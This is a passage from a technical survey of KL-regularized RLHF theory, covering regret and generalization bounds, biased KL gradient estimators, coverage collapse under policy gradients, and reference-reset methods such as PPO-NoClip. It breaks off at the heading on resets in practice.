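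The bound doesn't grow with $T$, but it grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. For pairwise comparisons and centred rewards between −1 and 1, it contains a factor of $e^{8/\beta}$, which is about 3,000 at $\beta = 1$ and $5.5\times10^{34}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. Temperature-zero regret also doesn't count the responses the learner samples during training, so a small total doesn't mean users saw few bad answers.

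Kang's simulations used six responses and values of beta between 1/3 and 1. Over 50 runs at each beta, online regret levelled off after about 100 of 200 rounds. Kang searched for a test problem with a large enough margin and used the 47th candidate. With fixed datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the average loss better than one proportional to $1/n$, with $R^2$ of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale. But the exponential curve has one more free parameter, which accounts for some of its advantage.

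### Regularized regret and true reward

Ji and colleagues caution that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret may not have optimal ordinary regret. For example, suppose the reference policy chooses uniformly among 100 responses, and one has a reward 0.1 higher than the rest. At beta = 0.1, the regularized optimum gives the best response only 2.7% of the time. A learner that used this policy from the start would have zero regularized regret, but over 10,000 rounds it would earn 973 less reward than always giving the best response. The reference policy would earn 990 less. At beta = 0.01, the regularized optimum would earn only about 4.5 less.

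With a uniform reference over $K$ responses, the earlier conversion to plain reward adds at most $\beta T\log K$ to the regret over $T$ rounds. Keeping this term below $\sqrt{KT}$ requires $\beta\le\sqrt{K/T}/\log K$, which is 0.022 for 100 responses and 10,000 rounds. This is below the switch at 0.1, so the regularized regret is also of order $\sqrt{KT}$. The conversion therefore does not improve on an ordinary bandit algorithm for plain reward.

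These theorems also assume that the feedback comes from the true reward. If a flawed judge supplies the ratings, low regret means only that the policies score well on the regularized objective under the judge's reward. Further rounds then bring the policy closer to the optimum for that flawed reward.

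## Generalization with an estimated penalty (2025–2026)

Most of the theorems so far assume that the learner knows the KL term exactly and finds the exact optimum. A real training run averages over a limited number of prompts and sampled responses, clips extreme log-ratios, and follows a gradient computed from those samples. Theorists can bound the errors from sampling and clipping. The gradient can cause a worse problem, because an estimator that gives the correct KL divergence on average can still have a gradient that pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

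### Three sources of error

Let $\ell(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a response. With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, developers measure

$$\hat J=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^K\Big[\hat r(x_i,y_{ij})-\beta\,\mathrm{clip}\big(\ell(x_i,y_{ij}),-\tau,\tau\big)\Big],$$

where clipping replaces any log-ratio outside the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$ with the nearest end of the range. Tang and colleagues bound the distance between this measurement and $J_\beta(\pi)$, the same policy's regularized objective with the true reward and the exact KL divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

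$$|\hat J-J_\beta(\pi)|\le\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\,\alpha}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon\sqrt{C}}_{\text{reward shift}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(|\ell|-\tau,0)\big]}_{\text{clipping}},\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right).$$

The sampling term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies because each response contributes a number from an interval of width $1+2\beta\tau$. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, this term is 0.067. Unlimited responses per prompt would lower it only to 0.044, because they give no information about other prompts.

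In the reward-shift term, $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. The factor $C$ is the average, over that distribution, of the squared ratio between a prompt–response pair's probability in deployment and its probability in the training data. The term comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind the chi-squared penalty, extended to changes in the prompts. If programming questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 20% of the prompts in deployment, $\sqrt C$ is 2.2 even with an unchanged policy.

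$C$ can grow exponentially with response length. If the probability ratios of 100 tokens are independent and each has a mean square of 1.1, $\sqrt C$ is 117. The bound then gives no information unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0085, although the policy is only about 5 nats from the reference. Developers also can't easily measure $\varepsilon$, because preference labels don't reveal the true reward.

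The bound doesn't apply directly when developers choose the policy using the same prompts. Tang and colleagues extend it with PAC-Bayes theory, which adds a complexity term that measures how far a distribution over parameters, chosen using the data, is from one fixed in advance. Choosing the best of 100 saved checkpoints adds $\log 100$ under the square root, which makes the sampling term about 50% larger. The complexity term can be much larger for unrestricted training. If it is 0.001 nats per parameter for a network with a billion parameters, the sampling term exceeds 1 with fewer than 500,000 prompts.

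*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses compression to reduce this complexity term. The bound depends on a model only through the model's measured reward and its probability under a fixed prior. If a fine-tuning update can be described in 1,000 bits under a suitable prior, the complexity term is 693 nats. With 10,000 prompts, a bound of the same square-root form would then have a leading term of about 0.19.

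### Choosing the clipping threshold

A higher threshold increases the sampling term and reduces the clipping term. Setting the derivative of their sum with respect to $\tau$ to zero gives

$$P_\pi\big(|\ell|>\tau\big)=2\alpha.$$

Tang and colleagues' rule therefore clips a fraction $2\alpha$ of the responses, whatever the value of $\beta$. That fraction is 4.4% in the example with 10,000 prompts, and 50% with 64 prompts and eight responses to each. With 16 prompts, $2\alpha$ exceeds 1 and the rule sets $\tau=0$, which removes the penalty.

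The rule makes this extreme recommendation because it minimizes a worst-case bound on measurement error without accounting for the loss from training on a clipped objective, which can be large. In the earlier example of an answer with reward 1 that the reference gives once in a million responses, the exact optimum at beta = 0.1 gives that answer 2.2% of the time. Clipping at $\tau=5$ lowers the penalty for always giving that answer from 1.38 to 0.5, and the clipped objective is highest for policies that give it at least 99.3% of the time.

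Tang and colleagues also note that choosing $\tau$ from the evaluation data makes the rule a heuristic, because their theorems assume a fixed threshold. Their main text has no experiments testing the rule.

### Prompts or more responses

If every response costs the same and prompts cost nothing extra, the sampling term is smallest with one response per prompt. In practice, a model first has to process the prompt, and it can reuse that work for further responses. If processing a prompt costs $c_p$ and generating a response costs $c_r$, Tang and colleagues derive

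$$K=\max\left\{1,\left(\frac{c_p}{c_r}\right)^{2/3}\right\}.$$

Four responses are worth generating for a long document that takes eight times as much compute to process as a response takes to generate, but only one for a short mathematics question with a long solution. A second formula accounts for variance and gives a higher number of responses when answers to the same prompt vary more than the average results of different prompts.

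These formulas are for measuring a policy's objective. They don't apply to training with GRPO, which needs at least two responses per prompt. With only one, the response's reward equals the group average, so its advantage is zero.

### Bounds based on stability

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the regularized gap of a trained policy using algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result changes when one training prompt is replaced. If the change is small, performance on the training prompts is a good guide to performance on new ones.

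| | Tang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Learned, any form | Exact, linear in fixed features |
| KL term | Sampled and clipped | Exact |
| Source of randomness | Prompts and responses | Prompts |
| Quantity bounded | Measurement error for one policy | Regularized gap |
| Rate | $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt{nK}$, plus reward-shift and clipping errors | $1/\sqrt n$, plus an optimization error |

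After $T$ steps, the optimization error is of order $T^{-1/4}$ for gradient ascent on all prompts and $T^{-1/8}$ for updates on one prompt at a time. Reducing this error to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts, takes about $n^2$ steps with the first method and $n^4$ with the second. For 1,000 prompts, that is a million or a trillion steps. Both methods use an exact average over all responses. Neither paper obtains the faster rate that the penalty's curvature gives a learner with an exact optimizer.

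The assumptions of Li and colleagues also remove most of what makes generalization difficult. With beta scaled to 1, the gradient of the training objective is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=V(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),$$

where $V$ is the average covariance of the response features under the current policy and $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. Every prompt's objective is highest at $\theta^*$, so the training prompts never pull the policy toward a wrong compromise. If $V$ has full rank, the optimum on the training prompts is exactly correct. Prompts matter only because a small set may leave some feature directions undetermined.

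Li and colleagues assume that the undetermined part of any feature vector shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. They describe the resulting rate as independent of dimension, but its constant depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V$. If only one of $n$ prompts reveals a direction, that direction's eigenvalue is of order $1/n$ and the bound becomes uninformative. In simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions that satisfied the coverage condition, the gap fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

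### A correct KL value with the wrong gradient

Software that differentiates a sampled KL estimate usually gets the wrong gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show. For any estimator $k$ computed from one response,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

The first term accounts for the change in the estimate for a given response, and the second accounts for the change in how often the policy produces that response. If developers put the estimate in the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term. If they subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, the policy gradient computes only the second.

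The correct gradient is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell\,\nabla\log\pi]$. Three estimators are common:

| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $\ell$ | Correct | Zero | Correct |
| k2 | $\frac12\ell^2$ | Biased | Correct | Biased |
| k3 | $e^{-\ell}-1+\ell$ | Correct | Gradient of forward KL | Reverse KL gradient minus forward KL gradient |

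The k1 entry in the loss column is zero because $\nabla\ell=\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero. For k2, differentiation gives $\ell\,\nabla\log\pi$, exactly what the correct gradient requires. For k3 it gives $(1-e^{-\ell})\,\nabla\log\pi$. The factor $e^{-\ell}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_3]=-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\nabla\log\pi]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

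Developers like k3 because its extra term, $e^{-\ell}-1$, averages to zero and usually reduces the variance. In the loss, however, this term supplies the entire penalty. Tang and Munos point out that doubling it would double the strength of the regularization without changing the average KL estimate.

The size of the error depends on how far the policy has moved. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the reference gives one of them 1% of the time. The table shows the gradient of the penalty with respect to that answer's logit, with the other logit fixed. A positive number means the penalty pushes that answer's probability down.

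| Current probability | Correct gradient | k1 in the loss | k3 in the loss | k3 in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.014 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 1.149 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.659 |
| 99% | 0.091 | 0 | 0.980 | −0.889 |

In the last row, using k3 in the reward pushes the policy even further from the reference. On average, this version maximizes reward minus beta times reverse KL plus beta times forward KL. Forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of an answer that the reference gives approaches zero, so the objective has no maximum.

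### Tokens and outdated samples

Most software adds up a KL estimate for each token. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio of token $t$. The correct gradient for the whole response is the average of

$$\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

because each token also affects the divergence of the tokens after it. Differentiating a separate k2 for each token keeps only the terms with $s=t$. For example, suppose the policy and the reference both choose the first token, A or B, with equal probability. After A, the policy diverges from the reference by 3 nats, and after B it doesn't diverge at all. The correct gradient discourages A, but the token-level one has no effect on the first choice.

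Token-level k3 in the loss gives a forward KL gradient for each token, but averages it over partial responses sampled from the current policy, whereas forward KL for whole responses would average over partial responses sampled from the reference. Tang and Munos therefore conclude that the token-level version doesn't give even a partial gradient of any established divergence between whole responses.

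Another error appears when an older copy of the policy generates the samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that even k2 then has a biased gradient, though usually less biased than the other two. It proposes an estimator with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. Only the gradient affects the update, so using k3 improves the reported KL value but not the training.

### Effects in training

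In tests with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos found that the policy drifted at random with k1 in the loss. With k3 in the loss, it approached the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one, even with more samples.

When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with beta = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL divergence. They suggest that forward and reverse KL behave similarly while the policy stays close to the reference. The difference was large when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion. Token-level k3 barely reduced the KL divergence, while the correct token-level gradient did reduce it, and the full-response gradient reduced it faster.

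Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3, placing each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, with beta between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every beta, as expected for an objective without a maximum. With k1 in the loss, training was often unstable, which they attribute to added noise. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

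Putting k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than putting k3 in the loss. For Qwen at beta = 0.05, the average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the corresponding advantages were 16% and 4%. Putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and in a separate test at beta = 0.1, this also beat k3 in the loss.

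These comparisons hold beta fixed, but the same beta can give very different penalty strengths. In the 99% row above, the k3 gradient in the loss is about eleven times the correct one. Shah and colleagues also found that a larger beta lowered accuracy, so some of the advantage of k1 in the reward may come from a weaker penalty. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing at equal KL divergence, and they found little difference. In a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without any penalty did best, so a correct gradient doesn't ensure that the penalty improves accuracy.

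The penalty was more useful when training used outdated samples. Training Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game was unstable without a penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. None of the four versions has an unbiased gradient in that setting.

The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that nearly every GRPO implementation still uses k3 in the loss. It recommends putting the KL term in the reward until libraries adopt a corrected version.

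### Which theorems still apply

Putting k1 in the loss gives the same average update as having no penalty, so guarantees for the regularized objective don't apply. With k3 in the loss, whole-response updates lead toward the forward-KL optimum. The convergence theorems of Mei, Cen and their colleagues don't apply to this case either, because both the gradient and the policy it leads toward are different. If the updates are token-level instead, the forward-KL formula may not hold.

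The change of optimum also undermines several results that depend on the exponential formula:

- For a reward range $R$, the optimum no longer obeys the limit of $e^{R/\beta}$ on how much it can multiply a response's probability. Song and colleagues rely on this limit for two-stage RLHF, and Wu and colleagues rely on it for greedy sampling. In the one-in-a-million example, the forward-KL optimum exceeds it by a factor of about 40.
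- The fast rates for reverse KL don't carry over. Forward KL has its own fast rates, with a worse known dependence on coverage.
- The argument that a small beta causes mode collapse becomes much weaker. In the earlier case of a reward advantage of 0.1 at beta = 0.001, the forward-KL optimum favours the better of two equally likely answers by only 200 to 1, instead of about $10^{43}$ to 1.

DPO avoids the problem because it trains on a fixed dataset, so ordinary differentiation gives the right gradient. HyPO adds a KL term estimated on samples from the current policy, so the gradient of that term must account for how the sampling distribution depends on the policy's parameters.

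Results that hold for any policy, such as the square-root limit on reward gains and Tang and colleagues' bound on measurement error, still apply when the penalty is estimated. At the start of training, neither k3 in the loss nor the exact penalty contributes any gradient on average, so low reward variance slows the first steps equally with either one.

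## Coverage during training and reference resets (2025–2026)

Most of the sample bounds so far assume the learner can compute the regularized optimum for any reward estimate. Actual training has to approach it with sampled responses and gradient steps, and the difficulty depends largely on how often the model produces good responses. If the reference policy rarely produces them, every algorithm needs many samples in the worst case. Even if it produces them often, gradient ascent can make the best response extremely rare while the average reward rises, and then take exponentially long to recover it. Regularly replacing the reference with the current policy prevents this in the cases theorists can analyse.

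### What poor coverage costs

Foster and colleagues measure computation by the number of responses a learner has to draw. The learner in their model can't list the possible responses, and it sees a response's features only after drawing it. A "weak oracle" supplies samples from the reference policy alone, while a "strong oracle" supplies samples from any policy in the learner's class. The class consists of linear softmax policies with $d$ features $\phi$:

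$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)/\beta}.$$

They construct problems with one prompt in which a learner has two options. It can make at least an eighth as many reward queries as there are possible responses, or it must draw at least on the order of

$$\min\big\{C_*,\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;e^{\beta^2d/2}\big\}$$

samples, even with the strong oracle. Here $C_*$ is single-policy concentrability, the largest probability ratio between the regularized optimum and the reference. In these problems, a policy is unlikely to produce the one good response unless its parameters already point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can search for that direction, which takes exponentially many samples in the number of features, or draw about $C_*$ responses from the reference until the good one appears. At beta = 0.05 with 8,000 features, both exponentials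 are about 22,000.

Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm achieves this dependence on coverage with the weak oracle. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference. It obtains rewards for a pair only when the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that earlier pairs left uncertain. Each labelled pair reduces the uncertainty, so the number of labels stays limited however many pairs it draws.

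The second phase repeatedly fits a reward function and samples from the corresponding softmax policy by rejection sampling. If a response's advantage over a comparison response is still too uncertain, the algorithm treats that advantage as zero. This keeps the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference's near $C_*$ for most prompts, so each accepted response takes about $C_*$ draws.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ below $\beta$, the algorithm needs about $d^2/(\beta\epsilon)$ labels and $C_* d^4/(\beta^4\epsilon^2)$ draws from the reference. With $d=100$ features, $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, that is 10 million labels and $10^{16}\,C_*$ draws, so the algorithm matches the lower bound only in its dependence on coverage. Each response to a user also takes about $C_*$ further draws from the reference, so the resulting policy isn't an ordinary language model.

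Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, Foster and colleagues prove that simpler exploration can't achieve the same combination of few labels and limited computation. A learner that explores only with policies from the linear softmax class, as XPO and online DPO do, can't keep the number of labels polynomial in $d$, $1/\beta$ and $1/\epsilon$ and also run in polynomial time, even if the running time may grow polynomially with $e^{1/\beta}$.

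Exploring token by token can reduce the runtime exponentially, because the runtime then depends on the largest probability ratio for a single token instead of $C_*$. The method requires the optimal policy to be a linear softmax at every token. Rewards that are linear in the features don't ensure this, since the optimal token probabilities also depend on soft values.

### Why pretraining loss doesn't reveal coverage

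Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to its data. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why a lower loss doesn't ensure better coverage. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution of the data and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. They define the coverage profile as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=P_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

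the share of the data to which the model gives less than roughly $1/N$ of the right probability. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a few very bad cases can disappear in the average.

Suppose each prompt has one correct answer, which the data always contain. In this case, cross-entropy equals KL divergence.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 13.5% on every prompt | 100% on 90% of prompts, 0.00003% on the rest |
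| Cross-entropy per answer | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Success rate with 100 samples | Over 99.99% | 90% |
| Response coverage | 7.4 | 327,000 |

The second model has the lower loss but is a much worse starting point for training on the hard prompts. Chen and colleagues prove that $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most the KL divergence divided by $\log(N/e)$. At $N=100$, this bound is 0.55 for the first model and 0.42 for the second, but the true values are 0 and 0.1, so ranking the models by the bound puts them in the wrong order.

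A similar mismatch appeared in models trained on a graph-reasoning task. KL divergence improved steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. With a few samples, both measures predicted success about equally well, but the coverage profile predicted it better with many samples.

Pretraining can produce good coverage even when its loss is high. Suppose an event occurs once in 1,000 examples and the training set has 500. With probability 61%, the event never appears, so maximum likelihood gives it probability zero and the KL divergence is infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of the data distribution. For models whose token probabilities are linear softmax functions of $d$ features, Chen and colleagues show that the badly covered share falls roughly as $d/n$ with $n$ training examples, almost regardless of response length, whereas KL divergence can grow in proportion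 to length.

That result applies to exact maximum likelihood. With one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the badly covered share can grow with response length, but normalizing the gradients removes this dependence. Measuring the coverage profile directly is usually impossible because it requires the true probabilities of the data. The theory also assumes that the data contain good responses to the tasks of interest.

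### How gradient ascent can lose the best response

Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee fast training. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a separate logit for each response and exact gradients, which make the method plain gradient ascent. For any $\epsilon$ up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt and rewards of at most 1, in which the reference has a response coverage of at most 6. The reference therefore produces a best response at least once in six draws on average.

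During training, however, response coverage worsens to $\exp(\Theta(1/\sqrt\epsilon))$, even though the average reward keeps rising. Let $C_t$ be the coverage at that point and $\alpha\le1/5$ the step size. The number of steps until the policy stays within $\epsilon$ of the maximum reward is then at least of order

$$\frac{C_t}{\alpha\sqrt\epsilon}.$$

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. It can occur with or without a KL penalty toward the base model, whatever the penalty's weight. On the same problem, just 26 samples from the base model include a best response with probability 99%.

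A simpler example shows how the collapse happens. The best response has reward 1 and starts with probability 0.2, and a mediocre one has reward 0.95 and starts with probability 0.4. A huge number of bad responses with reward 0 share the remaining 0.4, and each is so rare that its logit hardly changes. The table shows gradient ascent with a step size of 0.2 and no penalty, treating training as continuous.

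| Steps | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| About 600 | 0.016 | 0.94 |
| About 3.7 million | 0.00002 | 0.95 |
| About 9 million | 0.5 | 0.975 |

At the start, the gradient is 0.148 for the mediocre response's logit and 0.084 for the best response's. Probability moves to the mediocre response from both the bad responses and the best one. After 600 steps, when the reward has nearly levelled off, the mediocre response's gradient is about ten times the best response's. If the mediocre response's reward were 0.98 instead of 0.95, the best response's probability would fall to about $10^{-17}$.

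The initial reward variance is 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25 for rewards between 0 and 1, so low variance at the start isn't the cause. The variance falls to nearly zero later, once the policy almost always gives the mediocre response, and the Łojasiewicz lower bound on the gradient is then close to zero.

### Why the penalty acts too late

With a KL penalty, the gradient for one response's logit is

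$$\frac{\partial J_\beta}{\partial\theta(y)}=\pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-J_\beta(\pi)\right].$$

The penalty acts like a bonus of $\beta\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)$ for responses that have become rarer. This bonus grows only logarithmically, and the gradient multiplies it by $\pi(y)$, which shrinks much faster. When the best response in the example has become 10,000 times rarer, a penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ raises its effective reward by only 0.009, and the gradient multiplies that bonus by a probability of 0.00002.

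A larger beta would pull the policy back sooner but also keep it from reaching a high reward. In Huang and colleagues' construction, the policy can get within $\epsilon$ of the maximum reward only if beta is at most of order $\epsilon$. With beta that small, the penalty has a substantial effect only after coverage has become exponentially worse. For $\epsilon=0.001$, ignoring constants, the best response becomes about $5\times10^{13}$ times rarer, and even then the penalty raises its effective reward by only 0.03.

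The theorem is consistent with the geometric convergence that Mei and colleagues proved for penalized gradient ascent, because their rate depends on the smallest response probability and so can be exponentially slow.

### Resetting the reference

A strong penalty keeps each change to the policy small, but it holds back progress only if the reference stays fixed. Huang and colleagues therefore divide training into rounds and use the latest policy as the reference in each new round. They call the method approximate policy mirror descent (APMD). If the learner solves every round exactly, the formula for the regularized optimum gives

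$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the earlier mirror-descent update without a fixed penalty, so the policy after $t$ rounds is the regularized optimum for the original base model with weight $\beta/t$. Its regularized gap at that weight is zero, and the earlier conversion to plain reward then gives

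$$\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log(1/p)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\beta\log\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}}{t},$$

where $p$ is the base model's probability of giving a best response and $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}$ is its response coverage. The last step is Jensen's inequality. The best responses also become more likely in every round, because the update never lowers their odds against any other response.

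In the three-part example with beta = 1, exact rounds with a reference reset after each one raise the best response's probability from 20% to 27% after one round, 45% after ten and 99% after a hundred. With a fixed reference and the same beta, training would stop at 27%.

### Allowing for inexact rounds

A real learner solves each round only approximately, and errors could accumulate until the best response is lost. Huang and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen over $T$ rounds if each new policy satisfies

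$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\text{exact solution of the round}\big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{64\,\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)}.$$

The final policy's expected reward is then within $\beta\log(2\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}})/T$ of the maximum. For most prompts, every policy during training also gives a best response at least half as often as the base model does.

With beta = 1 and a response coverage of 6, reaching a shortfall of 0.01 takes 249 rounds, and each round must come within about $6\times10^{-9}$ nats of the exact solution. In this case, the guarantee of keeping half the base model's probability covers at least 80% of prompts. Huang and colleagues note that training recipes commonly take only one to four gradient steps on a batch before sampling again. The theorem therefore gives little direct support for those settings, although shorter rounds may work well in practice.

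### A simplified version of PPO

Huang and colleagues apply this result to PPO-NoClip, a version of PPO without clipping. In each round, the method samples a batch from the current policy, takes several gradient steps on that batch with a KL penalty toward the policy that produced it, and then resets the reference. Because the policy changes during the round, the method corrects for the outdated batch with importance weights, which are the ratio of each response's current probability to its probability when sampled.

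The analysis assumes linear softmax policies and rewards that are linear in the same features. Let $B$ be the largest feature length times the length of the true reward parameter. With $\beta=B$, the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to the reference's stays below $e^8\approx3{,}000$ throughout the round, and the ratio of the exact solution's probabilities to the current policy's stays below $e^4\approx55$. These constants are large, but they don't depend on the number of responses or on $\epsilon$. Because of these bounds, the gradient points usefully toward the round's solution and the importance weights stay bounded.

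Reaching a shortfall of $\epsilon$ takes about $T=B\log(2\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}})/\epsilon$ rounds. The number of gradient steps in a round is about one divided by the tolerance, or $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}T^2$ without logarithms. Multiplying the two gives the totals

$$\text{steps}\approx\frac{\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}B^3}{\epsilon^3},\qquad \text{samples}\approx\frac{\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}B^3\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{\epsilon^3},$$

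up to logarithmic factors, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.

These bounds are consistent with the hardness result of Foster and colleagues for learners that explore with ordinary softmax policies. That result applies only to learners whose number of reward labels doesn't grow with the coverage coefficient, whereas PPO-NoClip needs more labels as the coefficient increases because it gets a reward for every sampled response.

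The step bound for PPO-NoClip grows polynomially in $1/\epsilon$, while plain gradient ascent can need exponentially many steps. At moderate accuracy, however, the polynomial can be larger. With $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}=6$, $B=1$, a step size of 0.2 and all hidden constants set to 1, the PPO-NoClip bound is smaller only when $\epsilon$ is below roughly 0.006. Huang and colleagues also ran a simulation with exact gradients on a modified version of the hard problem, resetting the reference every 100 steps. Reward rose much faster than with a fixed reference, and coverage kept improving.

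### Clipping and regularization do different jobs

PPO was designed to clip importance weights instead of using a KL penalty, but Huang and colleagues give the two separate roles. The KL penalty determines each round's target and its distance from the current policy. Clipping limits how much a few large importance weights can distort an estimate from a finite batch.

In their second version, PPO-Lite, rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and the clipping range for importance weights is

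$$\big[e^{-2R/\beta},\;e^{2R/\beta}\big].$$

This is the narrowest range guaranteed to leave the round's exact solution unclipped. At $\beta=R$, it runs from 0.14 to 7.4. A stronger penalty calls for tighter clipping, so developers would need to tune the two together. An upper limit of 1.2, for instance, corresponds to a $\beta$ of about $11R$.

Clipping extends the sample bound to other policy classes. For a finite class $\Pi$ that contains every round's exact solution, PPO-Lite needs about $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}R^3\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^3$ samples, however large the importance weights become. But the theorem assumes that the learner can nearly maximize the clipped objective and doesn't bound the number of gradient steps this takes. For linear softmax policies, clipping has no theoretical benefit because the penalty already controls the ratios. It is still unknown whether clipping alone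 can prevent coverage collapse.

### Resets in squared-loss methods

Some training methods reset the reference without an explicit KL penalty. Rearranging the exact update for one round gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-b_t(x),$$

where $b_t(x)$ is the normalizing term. A learner can therefore fit log-ratios to rewards by least squares. The developers of the Kimi models used this approach, with the average reward in place of $b_t$ in Kimi K2. Rebel-OnPolicy, a variant of an earlier method called Rebel, samples two responses per prompt and fits the difference between them, which cancels $b_t$.

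| Method | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}B^3/\epsilon^3$ | $d\,\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}B^3/\epsilon^3$ |
| Kimi-style, average reward | $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\epsilon^{7/2}$ | $d\,\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\epsilon^{7/2}$ |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}B^3/\epsilon^3$ | $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{base}}B^3/\epsilon^3$ |

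The table omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on $\delta$, and all three rows assume linear softmax policies. The Kimi-style bound is worse because the average reward is slightly below the correct normalizing term. The resulting bias favours policies close to the current one, and controlling it takes a stronger penalty and more rounds.

Huang and colleagues also argue that online DPO is prone to coverage collapse because it keeps a fixed reference and has the same optimum as the fixed KL-regularized objective. This is plausible, but methods with the same optimum can follow different paths during training, and their lower bound is for gradient ascent on the regularized reward, not online DPO.

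### How far the guarantees reach

The exponential lower bound concerns specially constructed problems with a separate logit for each response. In a neural network, responses share parameters, which could make collapse milder or worse.

The full guarantees for resets assume fixed features that describe both the policy and the reward exactly. In a real network, features change during training, and the network may be unable to represent the exact solution of a round. The theory also treats each response as a single action, although importance weights can become very large for long responses.

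Resets also weaken the original penalty's limit on divergence from the base model. A fixed penalty keeps its weight $\beta$ throughout training, but with resets the effective weight after $t$ exact rounds is only $\beta/t$. With $\beta = 1$, the policy after 249 rounds is the optimum for a fixed penalty of about 0.004. If the reward is a flawed proxy, strong regularization within each round therefore gives no lasting protection against overoptimization. The theorem is about maximizing the stated reward, so it is better suited to rewards from a reliable answer checker than to those from a learned reward model.

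### Resets in practice

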